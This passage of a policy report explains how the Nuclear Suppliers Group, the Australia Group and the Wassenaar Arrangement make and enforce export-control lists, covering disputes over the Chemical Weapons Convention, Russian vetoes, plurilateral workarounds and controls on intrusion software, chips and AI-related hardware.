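If the group wants outside states to see its decisions as fair, the case for membership criteria is the stronger one, but there may be no criteria that all 48 members could accept. The present position also suits several members fairly well. India can buy reactors and fuel, its suppliers can sell them, China can keep India out of the group, and nobody has to decide whether to admit Pakistan. The group has admitted no new member since 2013. In 2022 the chair's statement to the NPT review conference still listed the participation of states outside the treaty as a subject under discussion. Tropepi's corresponding statement in May 2026 does not mention it.

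### What the group could still agree in 2025 and 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two members at war with each other. At their annual meeting in Warsaw that June, the members could not agree on a public statement, but they did agree on two small technical changes to the dual-use list, concerning machines that can make centrifuge rotors.

The same division has continued. In 2024 the members completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and found no need to change the rules. In Cape Town in 2025 they finished revising their advice on intangible technology transfers, such as files and training, and on how firms should organise compliance. They also met African governments that already use the guidelines or are considering them. The only change to the lists that year was the one to turboexpanders. In April 2026 the IAEA published the revised guidelines,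 which combine three years of such decisions, and in May it circulated the group's updated description of itself.

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes the same pattern across all four groups in 2025, as they continued to make small updates to their lists under severe strain. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russian vetoes have driven other members to act outside the group. Nuclear technology has been easier to manage because it changes slowly, so a list a few years old still covers most of what a weapons programme would need.

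Information sharing has suffered more than the control lists. Reitmann reports that members now share less with governments they regard as rivals. Officials can revise the list entry for a pump without much mutual trust, but a useful warning about a secret buyer may reveal how an intelligence service learned of the buyer. When warnings stop, a buyer refused by one member is more likely to succeed with another, and outside states cannot tell from the published guidelines that anything has changed.

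## The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention

In November 1983 Iran complained to the United Nations that Iraq was using chemical weapons against its troops. The Secretary-General sent specialists from Australia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, who confirmed in 1984 that Iraq had used mustard gas. McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* describes subsequent news reports that Iraq was also about to make the nerve agent sarin, using chemicals bought in Western countries and plants built by private West German firms.

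The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but did not cover their production. Iraq bought many of the materials for its chemical weapons through legitimate trade, because the chemicals had ordinary industrial uses and exporters mostly needed no licence to sell them.

### From eight chemicals to five lists

Several governments began to require licences to export certain chemicals in 1984. Australia's list, adopted that August, covered eight chemicals. Other countries chose different ones, and buyers soon looked for gaps between the lists. In April 1985 Australia proposed that the exporting countries adopt the same controls, and fifteen governments met at its embassy in Brussels that June. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, drew up the first common list of precursors, the chemicals used to make others, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia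 Group at 40*.

Australia has chaired the group since then and provides its small secretariat. Members decide by consensus, but have made this fairly quick for technical matters. Licensing officials can usually change a list at a working meeting without sending the change to the annual plenary. Between meetings, a proposal sometimes passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

The group's list had grown to 54 chemicals by 1992 and 63 by 2005. Scandals drove much of the expansion beyond that list. In the late 1980s journalists and governments exposed a network of Western suppliers that had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and members tightened their controls in response. In 1990 they began to address biological weapons too, because they had growing evidence that weapons programmes were using dual-use biological materials. The group now has five lists, covering precursors,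 chemical plants and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens.

These controls came too late to stop Iraq. Its worst chemical attack was in 1988, three years after the Brussels meeting, and killed as many as 5,000 civilians in the Kurdish village of Halabja. McCormack thought the group had probably made chemical weapons programmes harder to supply. But he also cited the British scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who found that the controls had encouraged new producers in Asia and Latin America, an example of backfilling by outside states. The controls still had some effect, because the new sellers charged more and could not deliver the same quantities.

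Members also had a selfish reason to keep their promises. Rabta had embarrassed the West German government, and McCormack had no doubt that members stayed in the group partly to avoid a similar scandal. A large chemical industry gains little from a precursor order compared with what it would lose if it were found to have supplied a nerve-gas plant. In terms of the furnace example, denying the sale was worth much more to members than the profit from making it.

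### One refused order and two members

Suppose a trading company in an outside state orders 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol from a firm in member A. Textile printers and ink makers use thiodiglycol, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. The company says a textile plant will use it.

The chemical is on the common list, so the firm applies for a licence. A's officials work through the factors in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). Many of these resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria for dual-use items. Because the buyer is a middleman, the officials also ask whether it can produce an authenticated certificate that names the final user. The plant prints far too little cloth to need 20 tonnes. A refuses the licence and sends the other members a denial notification.

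The company then approaches a firm in member B. B's officials find A's notice, and the no-undercut rule requires them to consult A before licensing an "essentially identical" export. For a chemical, this means the same chemical and, on the natural reading of the text, the same consignee. Quantity is not part of the definition, so the company cannot avoid the rule by ordering a different amount.

A explains its doubts about the plant. B may know something that A does not, perhaps because its diplomats have visited the plant and seen a new production line, and may approve the sale after the two have talked. The guidelines leave every licensing decision to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the government concerned.

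The buyer can get around the rule by ordering a different precursor or by ordering through a new company with a different name. B then has no duty to consult A, though a careful official may notice that the new company resembles the old one. The duty also ends when A's refusal expires or A withdraws it.

Refusals under a catch-all control do not trigger the rule. If A had refused to export an unlisted chemical because of an intelligence warning, B could sell that chemical without contacting A. The guidelines only encourage members to tell each other about such refusals. This is a weakness because a buyer who can read the published lists will try to use chemicals that are not on them.

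### The dispute over Article XI

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans chemical weapons for every party and has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. McCormack described the Australia Group as a measure to slow the spread of these weapons until the Convention took effect. Many states outside the group had understood it the same way and expected its controls on treaty parties to end.

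Critics of the Australia Group relied on Article XI of the Convention, which requires parties to carry out the Convention without hampering each other's economic or technological development, and to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for permitted purposes. Parties may not maintain restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". They must also review their existing trade regulations to make them consistent with the Convention's object and purpose.

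During the negotiations, non-aligned states argued that this article would rule out barriers to trade in chemicals between parties. Australia tried to reassure them. On 6 August 1992 its ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the group's members would review their controls in the light of the Convention's implementation, "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties in full compliance with it.

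The Australia Group's members kept and expanded their controls, maintaining that their licensing was already consistent with the Convention. When Iran ratified the Convention in 1997, it attached a declaration that exclusive export control groups should disband and that it rejected any chemical export controls the Convention did not provide for. In June 2002 the members adopted formal guidelines and described their licensing as "non-discriminatory", in a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced.

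Those guidelines cite Article XI, but their commitment is narrower. Article XI protects trade for peaceful purposes, whereas the guidelines are meant only to avoid impeding trade that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons, and almost any dual-use chemical could contribute to one. The test for refusing a licence is fairer to buyers than that wording suggests, because officials are to refuse only if they judge that the item is intended for weapons or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

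Iran's strongest argument rests on the Convention as a whole. An annex to the Convention already restricts transfers of the chemicals on its schedules, most strictly to states that have not joined. If the drafters had also wanted parties to withhold ordinary industrial chemicals from each other on suspicion, they could have added a rule for it. The Australia Group's list also includes chemicals that are not on the schedules, such as potassium fluoride.

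The Convention also allows a party that suspects another of cheating to demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but no state did so in the Convention's first 25 years. A government can refuse an export licence on the same suspicion without showing anyone its evidence or giving the buyer a hearing. Iran had a further grievance because Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers with weapons made from Western supplies, and the suppliers' governments were now judging whether Iran could be trusted with chemicals.

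The members respond by citing other articles of the same treaty. Article I forbids a party to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons, and Article VI requires it to ensure that toxic chemicals and precursors are transferred only for permitted purposes. Neither article makes an exception for recipients that have joined the Convention. Article XI forbids only restrictions that are incompatible with these duties. So if A has good evidence that the thiodiglycol is meant for a weapon, the Convention requires it to refuse. *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, makes this argument on the group's behalf. It adds that licensing affects sales to only a few countries, but gives no figures.

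Syria is the members' best evidence against dropping export controls for every party to the Convention. It joined in 2013, declared a weapons programme and hid part of it. The Australia Group (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OPCW described a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment left by the former government.

The members have the better argument on the narrow legal question of whether a government may refuse a suspicious order from a treaty party. But that argument does not explain Australia's 1992 offer to remove controls, because if the Convention had always required them, there was nothing to remove. Members can reply that they promised relief only to states in full compliance, but they also decide which states those are, so no outside state could ever show that they had broken the promise. The same difficulty is central to the dispute over Article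 IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The dispute spread to biology when the group extended its controls to biological items. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar clause on peaceful cooperation, Article X, and the group became a major point of contention in negotiations on a protocol to verify that treaty. The members' case is somewhat stronger here because the treaty has no inspectors whose checks suppliers could rely on.

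### How outside states came to use the lists

Many developing countries in the 1990s and 2000s saw the Australia Group's work as incompatible with disarmament, according to an introduction to a 2024 collection on the group, *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, published by *The Trench*, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Over the same period, a growing number of countries outside the group began to use its lists.

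The attacks of 11 September 2001 made governments more willing to accept export controls, because a terrorist group might buy what it needed from any country with weak laws. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which makes it binding on every state. Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which were on the Council but not in the Australia Group, voted for it.

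The resolution requires each state to have "appropriate effective" controls on exports and trans-shipment, meaning the transfer of cargo through its ports. It does not mention the Australia Group, but it calls for national control lists and defines the materials concerned partly by reference to "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", which leads governments looking for a list to the supplier groups. It also provides that nothing in it changes the rights and obligations of parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so both sides could support it without conceding anything on Article XI.

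This made the lists much easier to adopt. A government that had spent a decade criticizing the group could now require licenses for the same precursors and describe this as compliance with the United Nations. The European Union and the United States also paid for training and legal advice.

Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, finds that most of the states that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of the group's lists. Some used them as a reference when writing their own lists. Others adopted the European Union's dual-use list, which combines the lists of all four supplier groups, so they may have adopted the Australia Group's entries without giving the group much thought. Singapore and the Philippines use the lists. China, which has never been a member, issued rules in 2002 that require licences for dual-use biological items and for some chemicals not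 on the Convention's schedules.

Far fewer states have been willing to associate themselves with the group by name. Since 2014, an outside state has been able to become an adherent by notifying the chair, with no vote or inspection. Kazakhstan did so in 2015 and was the only adherent for ten years. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to follow but had not notified the chair when Brockmann wrote. He counted four adherents to the Missile Technology Control Regime and six to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

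Albania became the second adherent on 20 May 2025 (Australia Group, 2025), and Montenegro followed later that year. Both are candidates to join the European Union, and membership would require them to adopt the EU's dual-use list anyway, so their decisions are weak evidence that the group has become more attractive to other countries.

Brockmann's interviews suggest why other governments don't adhere. Some regard adherence as second-class membership, and the group is vague about what adherents receive in return. Others think that controlling the chemicals and pathogens covered by the two conventions is enough. Governments that do adhere may still disagree about who should write the rules. Kazakhstan, an adherent, has voted for all three of China's General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses, which many states read as criticism of the supplier groups.

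Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined the Australia Group since 2007. All applicants must belong to both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, as India did.

### The group at forty and AI-assisted design

Brockmann credits the Australia Group with the most consistent record of the four in agreeing changes to its lists. But he points out that the group has had no major reform in ten years, publishes very little practical guidance for other countries, and depends on Australia for its chair, its secretariat and much of its public work. It meets at most twice a year and gets little attention from senior politicians.

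As early as 2022, according to Brockmann, a guest speaker told the Australia Group's plenary about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. The underlying experiment was by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who took a model that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it generate them instead. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

Four years later the group was still at the discussion stage. In both 2025 and 2026 the chair reported that members had talked about AI and noted "both its benefits and risks", but announced no control on AI models. Brockmann's study mentions AI only in passing, as a technology that several groups and smaller coalitions may all try to control at once.

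The group has done more about the machines that turn a design into a substance. Since 2021 it has controlled certain software for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. More recently it added instruments that make peptides automatically. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some are toxins. The United States put that decision into law in December 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*. A licensing officer can check a synthesiser's specifications and its buyer, which is much harder for an AI model that anyone can download.

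For know-how and software, Brockmann recommends that the group explain the limits of lists and make more use of catch-all controls, which do not depend on them. This would let officials react faster to new biological design tools, but it would also put more refusals outside the no-undercut rule, which exempts catch-all controls. If one member refused to let a firm share a design model with a suspicious laboratory, another member could let its own firm share a similar model without consulting the first. Members would have to extend the rule to catch-all refusals for the approach to work well.

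### Working without Russia

Russia has never belonged to the Australia Group, which became an advantage after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia chaired the Missile Technology Control Regime at the time, and most members stopped working with the Russian chair. Neither that regime's plenary nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group's produced an agreed public statement that year. The Australia Group, by contrast, strongly condemned Russia's actions.

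The Australia Group also kept changing its lists. In 2022 it added four marine toxins and removed cholera toxin. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American licensing agency, implemented decisions from four further meetings in 2023 and 2024, and the group made more changes in 2025 and 2026.

Russia's absence does not explain all of this. The Nuclear Suppliers Group managed small technical changes while Russia was a member, and the Wassenaar Arrangement could still publish a statement in 2022 because its chair can issue one without consensus. The Australia Group's chair can do the same. If Russia were the main obstacle to reform in supplier groups, the Australia Group should have reformed itself, since it is the only one without Russia, but it has not.

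The clearest difference is in what members can say and ask for together. They now discuss Russia as a proliferation concern alongside Iran and North Korea. In June 2026 they deplored the use of riot control agents as a weapon against Ukraine, which is a member, and expressed grave concern about the alleged use of chloropicrin, a choking agent. They also called on all countries to strictly control chloropicrin exports. If Russia had been a member, it could have blocked any such joint decision, and other members would have had good reason to withhold intelligence about Russian purchases.

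But the group has no forum in which to ask Russia to refuse a dangerous buyer, and its criticism of Russia makes it easier to portray as an alliance. At the OPCW in March 2026, Australia, the group's permanent chair, condemned Russia over the Novichok nerve agent attacks and, in the same speech, presented the group as a support for the Convention (Australian Government, 2026). A state that already doubted the group's neutrality could take the speech as confirmation.

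Such doubts have practical consequences, as the case of chloropicrin shows. Farmers use it to fumigate soil, and producers outside the group can sell it. Members can stop their own exports to Russia, but stopping exports from other countries depends on governments that had no part in the decision.

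## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the lists agreed without Russia

During the Cold War, a Japanese firm needed its government's permission to sell a controlled machine to the Soviet Union. Japan also had to submit the sale to COCOM, the Western export control committee, where any other member could veto it. COCOM eventually had seventeen members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and thirteen European members of NATO. It had no treaty or charter, and its staff of about thirty worked in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American security organisation NTI.

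Governments accepted a veto over their trade because they agreed on the adversary, and that reason disappeared with the Soviet bloc. In 1990 COCOM began helping Eastern European states set up their own export controls. In 1992 it opened a forum for 42 countries, aimed at gradually lifting its restrictions, and in April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in advanced technology. That November, COCOM's members decided to close it. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), they had concluded that a focus on East and West was no longer the right basis for export controls. COCOM closed on 31 March 1994, but its members kept using its control lists at home until it had a successor.

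### From a veto on sales to a veto on lists

Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks on a successor to CoCom in September 1995. That December the governments agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is named after the Dutch town where they met. Its first plenary, in April 1996, broke off without consensus, and 33 founding states approved the final text in July.

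The Arrangement names no target, and its members declare that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". They promise to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related technology, and to cooperate more closely if a state's behaviour becomes a cause for serious concern. But they take all decisions by consensus, so Russia can block a common policy towards itself or any state it wants to protect.

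Each Wassenaar member decides alone whether to license a sale. COCOM's veto over exports would have been hard to keep with Russia as a member, since Russia could have used it to block American sales. The founders kept the consensus rule for changing the control lists and admitting new members, so any member can stop the group from listing a new technology.

The Munitions List covers weapons, and the Dual-Use List covers items such as electronics, computers, lasers and sensors. The Dual-Use List has two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, for items that need more caution. Members commit to controlling everything listed, but Russia and Ukraine qualified this in a footnote that calls the Dual-Use List "a reference list" to help in selecting dual-use goods. France had the same reservation until 2009. Russia can veto changes to the list even though it has never fully accepted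 it as a commitment.

A member's reporting duties depend on which list an item is on. Suppose member A refuses to sell an outside state's navy a sonar from the Sensitive List. A must notify the other members within 60 days, and the notice normally names the buyer, the stated use and the reason for the refusal. Another member, B, may then sell the same sonar to the same navy without asking anyone, but if A's refusal is less than three years old, B must notify the other members afterwards, within 60 days. For items outside the two annexes, A reports its refusals as totals twice a year, and B does not have to notify anyone.

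The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists Wassenaar's lack of a no-undercut rule as one of its main differences from COCOM. B would have had quite different duties if the same sale had fallen under another export control arrangement.

| Group | What B must do if A has refused the sale |
|---|---|
| COCOM, for a buyer in the Soviet bloc | Get the other members' agreement before selling |
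| Nuclear Suppliers Group and Australia Group | Consult A before selling |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Tell the other members after approving the sale |

Twice a year, members also report their deliveries of major weapons and the total licences they have granted for sensitive items. These duties apply only to exports to non-members. If Germany refuses to sell a laser to a Russian firm, it does not have to tell the other members, because Russia is also a member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, adds that members' export controls differ in practice.

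### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the Dual-Use List. Human rights groups had pressed for this after repeated cases of repressive governments using such products (Ruohonen and Kimppa, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, 2019). One entry covered systems for monitoring internet traffic, and the other concerned "intrusion software", meaning programs that break into a computer or phone.

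To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The control applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with such software, and to the technology for developing it.

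Security researchers objected because their own work fits this description. Suppose a researcher finds that a web browser mishandles very long addresses, which could let an attacker overwrite part of its memory and make it run other code. Modern operating systems make this harder by loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. To prove the flaw is dangerous, the researcher writes a short program, called an exploit, that gets around this protection. The exploit defeats a countermeasure and changes the browser's execution path, so it meets both parts of the definition, as a spy's exploit would.

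The researcher now wants to warn the browser's maker, which is in another country. A private warning gives the maker time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, but explaining how the exploit works could count as exporting controlled technology. Publishing the exploit would probably not need a licence, because the Arrangement exempts software in the public domain. The rule could therefore have discouraged researchers from warning makers privately, even though that is safer than publishing.

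These worries became public in May 2015, when the American Commerce Department proposed rules to put the control into law. The proposal expressly covered products that test a network's defences by attacking it, and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. A Google spokesperson called the rules dangerously broad and vague, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that they would harm research. Security companies including FireEye and Synack formed a coalition against the proposal, and the department withdrew it in July.

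The United States had agreed to the control in 2013 but now wanted to remove it. But deleting an entry also takes consensus, and the American negotiators who reopened the matter in December 2016 got only part of what they wanted. The 2018 list exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response but keeps the concept of intrusion software. The European Union copied the definition into its own law that year, while American implementation was still stalled when Ruohonen and Kimppa wrote, so members were applying different rules five years after accepting the same text.

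Ruohonen and Kimppa consider even the amended text ambiguous. They also point out that the definition is too narrow as well as too broad, since it misses the many attacks that exploit a mistake in a program's logic without making it run instructions supplied from outside. A licensing officer can compare a pump's pressure with a threshold, but an exploit has no equivalent measurement, and its danger depends mostly on who uses it and for what.

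The entry on internet monitoring caused much less trouble. A system needs a licence only if it works on a national-scale network, analyses and indexes the content of traffic, searches it for identifiers such as names or email addresses, and maps people's relationships. Few harmless products do all of this, so the entry does not cover ordinary network security tools. A supplier group can therefore list harmful software with some precision if that software has a combination of functions, or a scale of operation, that ordinary products lack.

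A software control may not last even if its threshold is clear. In 1998 the members defined strong encryption by key length, which anyone can check. But demand for secure communications was growing and companies wanted to sell encryption, and in 2000 the European Union abolished its controls on encryption trade between its members. The United States soon relaxed its controls on exports to EU members and some other countries.

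AI models would raise both problems. A model's measurable features, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, are only a rough guide to what a particular user could do with it. The public-domain exemption would also probably cover any model whose developer had published its weights.

### What Russia blocked and what still passed

Wassenaar was already slow to add technologies before 2022, and the pandemic prevented any plenary between 2019 and late 2022. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia also vetoed additions that other members had been ready to accept.

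The Arrangement keeps its discussions confidential, so there is no public record of how each member responded to each proposal. But in May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the European Commission's top trade official, referred to controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", as Export Compliance Daily reported in *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*.

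The best guide to the missing items is what other members then controlled without the group. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) set out American controls on technologies that the Arrangement had not yet adopted:

- quantum computers and equipment for them, including cooling systems and chips that work at 4.5 kelvin (about −269 °C) or colder;
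- chipmaking technology, including certain etching machines, electron microscopes, the patterned masks used in EUV lithography, and know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a newer design for advanced chips;
- high-precision 3D printers for metal parts, which can be used in aircraft and missiles;
- know-how for coatings that protect heat-resistant ceramics in engines.

The American rule does not identify who prevented the controls from being adopted. According to SIPRI, a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions. The law firm Covington writes in *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) that Russia cast vetoes "along with a few other States", but does not name those states. If Covington is right, the group would still have trouble reaching consensus without Russia.

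Russia did not block every change to the control lists. NTI reports that members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022, and clarified entries on optical sensors and rocket propulsion in 2023. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that members no longer considered militarily significant.

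These updates keep the existing lists usable, and removing an obsolete entry saves exporters in every member state some paperwork. But the chair's statement mentions no new control on quantum computers or chipmaking. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 5 December.

Admissions have also stopped. The last new member was India, which joined in 2017. Montenegro began trying to join about ten years ago, and its government says it meets every formal condition. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document that blames Russia and says it has obstructed the admission of new members for some time. The Russian embassy did not answer questions about this. The European Commission has reported that one member, which it did not name, also blocked Albania's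 accession.

Montenegro's exclusion has little effect on its exports, because the country already applies the Arrangement's rules. But the exclusion matters politically, because the European Union expects Montenegro to pursue membership in the Arrangement as it prepares to join the Union. Russia can therefore delay part of Montenegro's effort to move closer to the West.

### Parallel controls and the American licence exception

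The other members could not put the blocked technologies on the Wassenaar list, but no rule prevented them from imposing national controls on the same items. Controls that willing states adopt in parallel when a larger group cannot agree are called plurilateral. France introduced controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. Britain followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. Norway and Japan added theirs that autumn; Japan wanted to "supplement" the Arrangement.

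SIPRI notes that states have been adopting controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed within the Arrangement. The Arrangement's experts had done much of the difficult work of choosing definitions and thresholds, so governments could use similar wording in their own controls even though Russia had vetoed the formal listing.

Parallel controls hinder trade among the states that adopt them, because a new control normally requires a licence for every destination, including close partners. The American rule of 6 September 2024 dealt with this through a licence exception, which lets exporters send an item without applying for a licence to countries that have put equivalent controls on it.

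Suppose an American firm sells amplifiers that read the faint signals inside a quantum computer. When the rule came out, the firm could ship them to Canada without applying for a licence because Canada had an equivalent control on them. It had to apply to ship them to Australia, which had so far matched only the control on low-temperature chips in the same list entry. Officials would review that application with a presumption of approval, and an application for China with a presumption of refusal. They would decide case by case for countries in neither category, considering, among other things, whether the export might strengthen the military of a restricted country.

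The exception gives other governments a reason to match the American controls, because their laboratories and companies then get supplies with less delay. They can also match them one item at a time. A government that is ready to control quantum chips but not 3D printers can benefit from the exception for the chips alone, whereas full membership of a supplier group normally means accepting the whole list.

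CSIS, in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, counted 24 eligible technologies and eleven states that had introduced or announced similar controls (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia). Several of the 24 are software or know-how for machines covered by another entry, so the number of distinct technologies is smaller. The eleven states do not include Canada, although Covington describes it as eligible from the start. On 17 September, eleven days after the rule took effect, officials added Denmark and Finland to the table of eligible items and destinations and revised Japan's entries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

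Controls on sharing knowledge with people caused more difficulty than controls on machines. American law can treat sharing controlled know-how with a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. More than half of American degrees in quantum science go to temporary residents, and the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that requiring individual licences for researchers from restricted countries would be "devastating" to progress in the field. It gave them a general licence instead, on condition that employers report each year on who has access. A group that tried to control AI know-how would face the same choice between restricting knowledge and retaining researchers.

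The arrangement also leaves room for backfilling, because a state qualifies for the exception by controlling an item at equivalent technical thresholds, regardless of which buyers it approves. If the United States blocks the sale of a cooling system to a suspicious laboratory, a partner could let its own manufacturer sell the laboratory a similar system and still meet the condition. Wassenaar's denial notices do not help, because members must send them only for items on the Wassenaar list. The partners may warn each other privately, but the published condition does not require them to consult.

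### The European Union's own additions

The European Union had a further reason to act together. Goods move freely between its member states, but each state had to decide for itself whether to control the blocked items. Dombrovskis warned that a buyer could obtain a product from a country that controlled its export, move it to one that did not, and ship it abroad from there. Companies also faced different rules in different member states. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that the deadlock in Vienna had led to more unilateral decisions within the Union.

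In May 2024, EU member states' ministers asked for further study of a legal act that would temporarily add items to the EU's common dual-use list, which otherwise follows the supplier groups. The additions would reflect "commitments accepted by the Member States" within those groups. This wording provides a way around the veto, because France and Germany can accept a proposed entry even if Russia blocks the Arrangement from adopting it.

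The Commission's update of September 2024 still followed the groups' decisions. A year later the Commission went beyond them and added quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems, chipmaking machines, integrated circuits, high-temperature coatings and 3D printers. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that this was the Commission's first such move without international consensus since the invasion of 2022. The same update included peptide synthesisers, which the Australia Group had agreed to control, so not every item was added because of a Russian veto.

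The Commission repeated the method on 14 September 2026. The new update carries out decisions that the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made in 2025, and adds commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The additions include equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks, machines that clean single wafers, and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The rules were to take effect on publication, after the Council and the European Parliament had two months to examine them.

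The chips make this update especially relevant to AI, because the EU's common controls now cover more of the hardware that AI developers may need. The European list still names no target country, but it now includes controls that Russia has not accepted. Outside states can therefore see it either as a continuation of Wassenaar or as a Western list that uses Wassenaar's terms.

For companies inside the Union, one European list is simpler than 27 national ones. But it is likely to differ more from the formal Wassenaar list with each year of deadlock. An outside state that copies the formal list will not control all the items that European exporters must now license, and a buyer could look for a supplier there.

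### Whether to keep a veto-holder inside

American and European officials began discussing a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024. The phrase can mean either removing Russia from the Arrangement or carrying on without its agreement. CSIS doubts that Russia can be removed. The Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, so removal would take a unanimous decision, and Russia would be unlikely to vote for it. CSIS also sees little chance that Russia will leave voluntarily, because membership gives it international status and lets it block proposals that could harm it.

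The members other than Russia could leave and found a new group. CSIS thinks most governments would find this impractical, partly because many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists. Some members might also refuse to join. India and Turkey, which belong to the present group, could see an organisation designed to exclude Russia as an alliance they had not agreed to join. European governments worry that a new group would openly target China and put their trade at risk.

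CSIS is more hopeful about the licence exception, but says it works only if governments know which countries have companies that can make the item. A state may control quantum computers and still miss a small firm that supplies an essential part. CSIS's count of eleven states in late 2024 did not include South Korea, a Wassenaar member with an important chip industry. If partners do not adopt equivalent controls, CSIS thinks the United States may return to rules that reach foreign companies directly.

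The main argument for keeping Russia inside is that the old list remains useful and no member can remove items from it alone. Russia cannot delete lasers, for example, because changes require consensus, the same rule that stops members from adding quantum computers. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel use similar controls without belonging to the Arrangement. In August 2026 György Molnár, the head of the Arrangement's secretariat, told the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty that the lists are "a public good" for all countries and that the group holds regular talks with 45 partners outside it (*General Debate Statement*, 2026). That description is easier to defend for a list that Russia, Ukraine, India and the United States have all accepted than for one drafted by American allies.

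Russia's membership also gives other members a reason to share less information, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia receives every notice of a refused sensitive export and may supply the buyer itself. It also sees proposals for new entries to the control list, so it learns which technologies other governments consider militarily important before any control exists.

On balance, the members have good reason to keep the Arrangement for what it can still do and to control newer technologies outside it. Expelling Russia is not a real option, and leaving would put a widely used list at risk without giving the members any freedom to act that they don't already have. The case for keeping the Arrangement could weaken if Wassenaar's experts stopped producing shared drafts, because parallel controls would then lose their common source and governments would have to negotiate each definition among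 themselves.

This way around a veto also depends on how much of the supply the vetoing country controls. Russia can block a decision on chipmaking equipment, but its firms are not among the dominant suppliers, so the other members can control most of the trade without it. If the Netherlands refused to control its lithography machines, matching rules in ten other countries would not make up for its refusal. Taiwan has most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing but no seat in the Arrangement, so even a unanimous decision by the members would apply to its factories only if Taiwan chose to follow it.

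## The 2023 understandings on chipmaking equipment

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, before any ally had agreed to match it and without a decision in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, names China throughout. It cites China's military modernisation, including the use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and the surveillance of its citizens.

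### What the October rules covered

Officials wanted to keep China from making advanced chips while still letting it buy machines for older ones. They set a separate cutoff between advanced and older chips for each of three chip types, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine.

| Kind of chip | Use | Counts as advanced if it has |
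|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculation | Non-planar transistors, at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or below |
| DRAM | Short-term memory | A half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND | Long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

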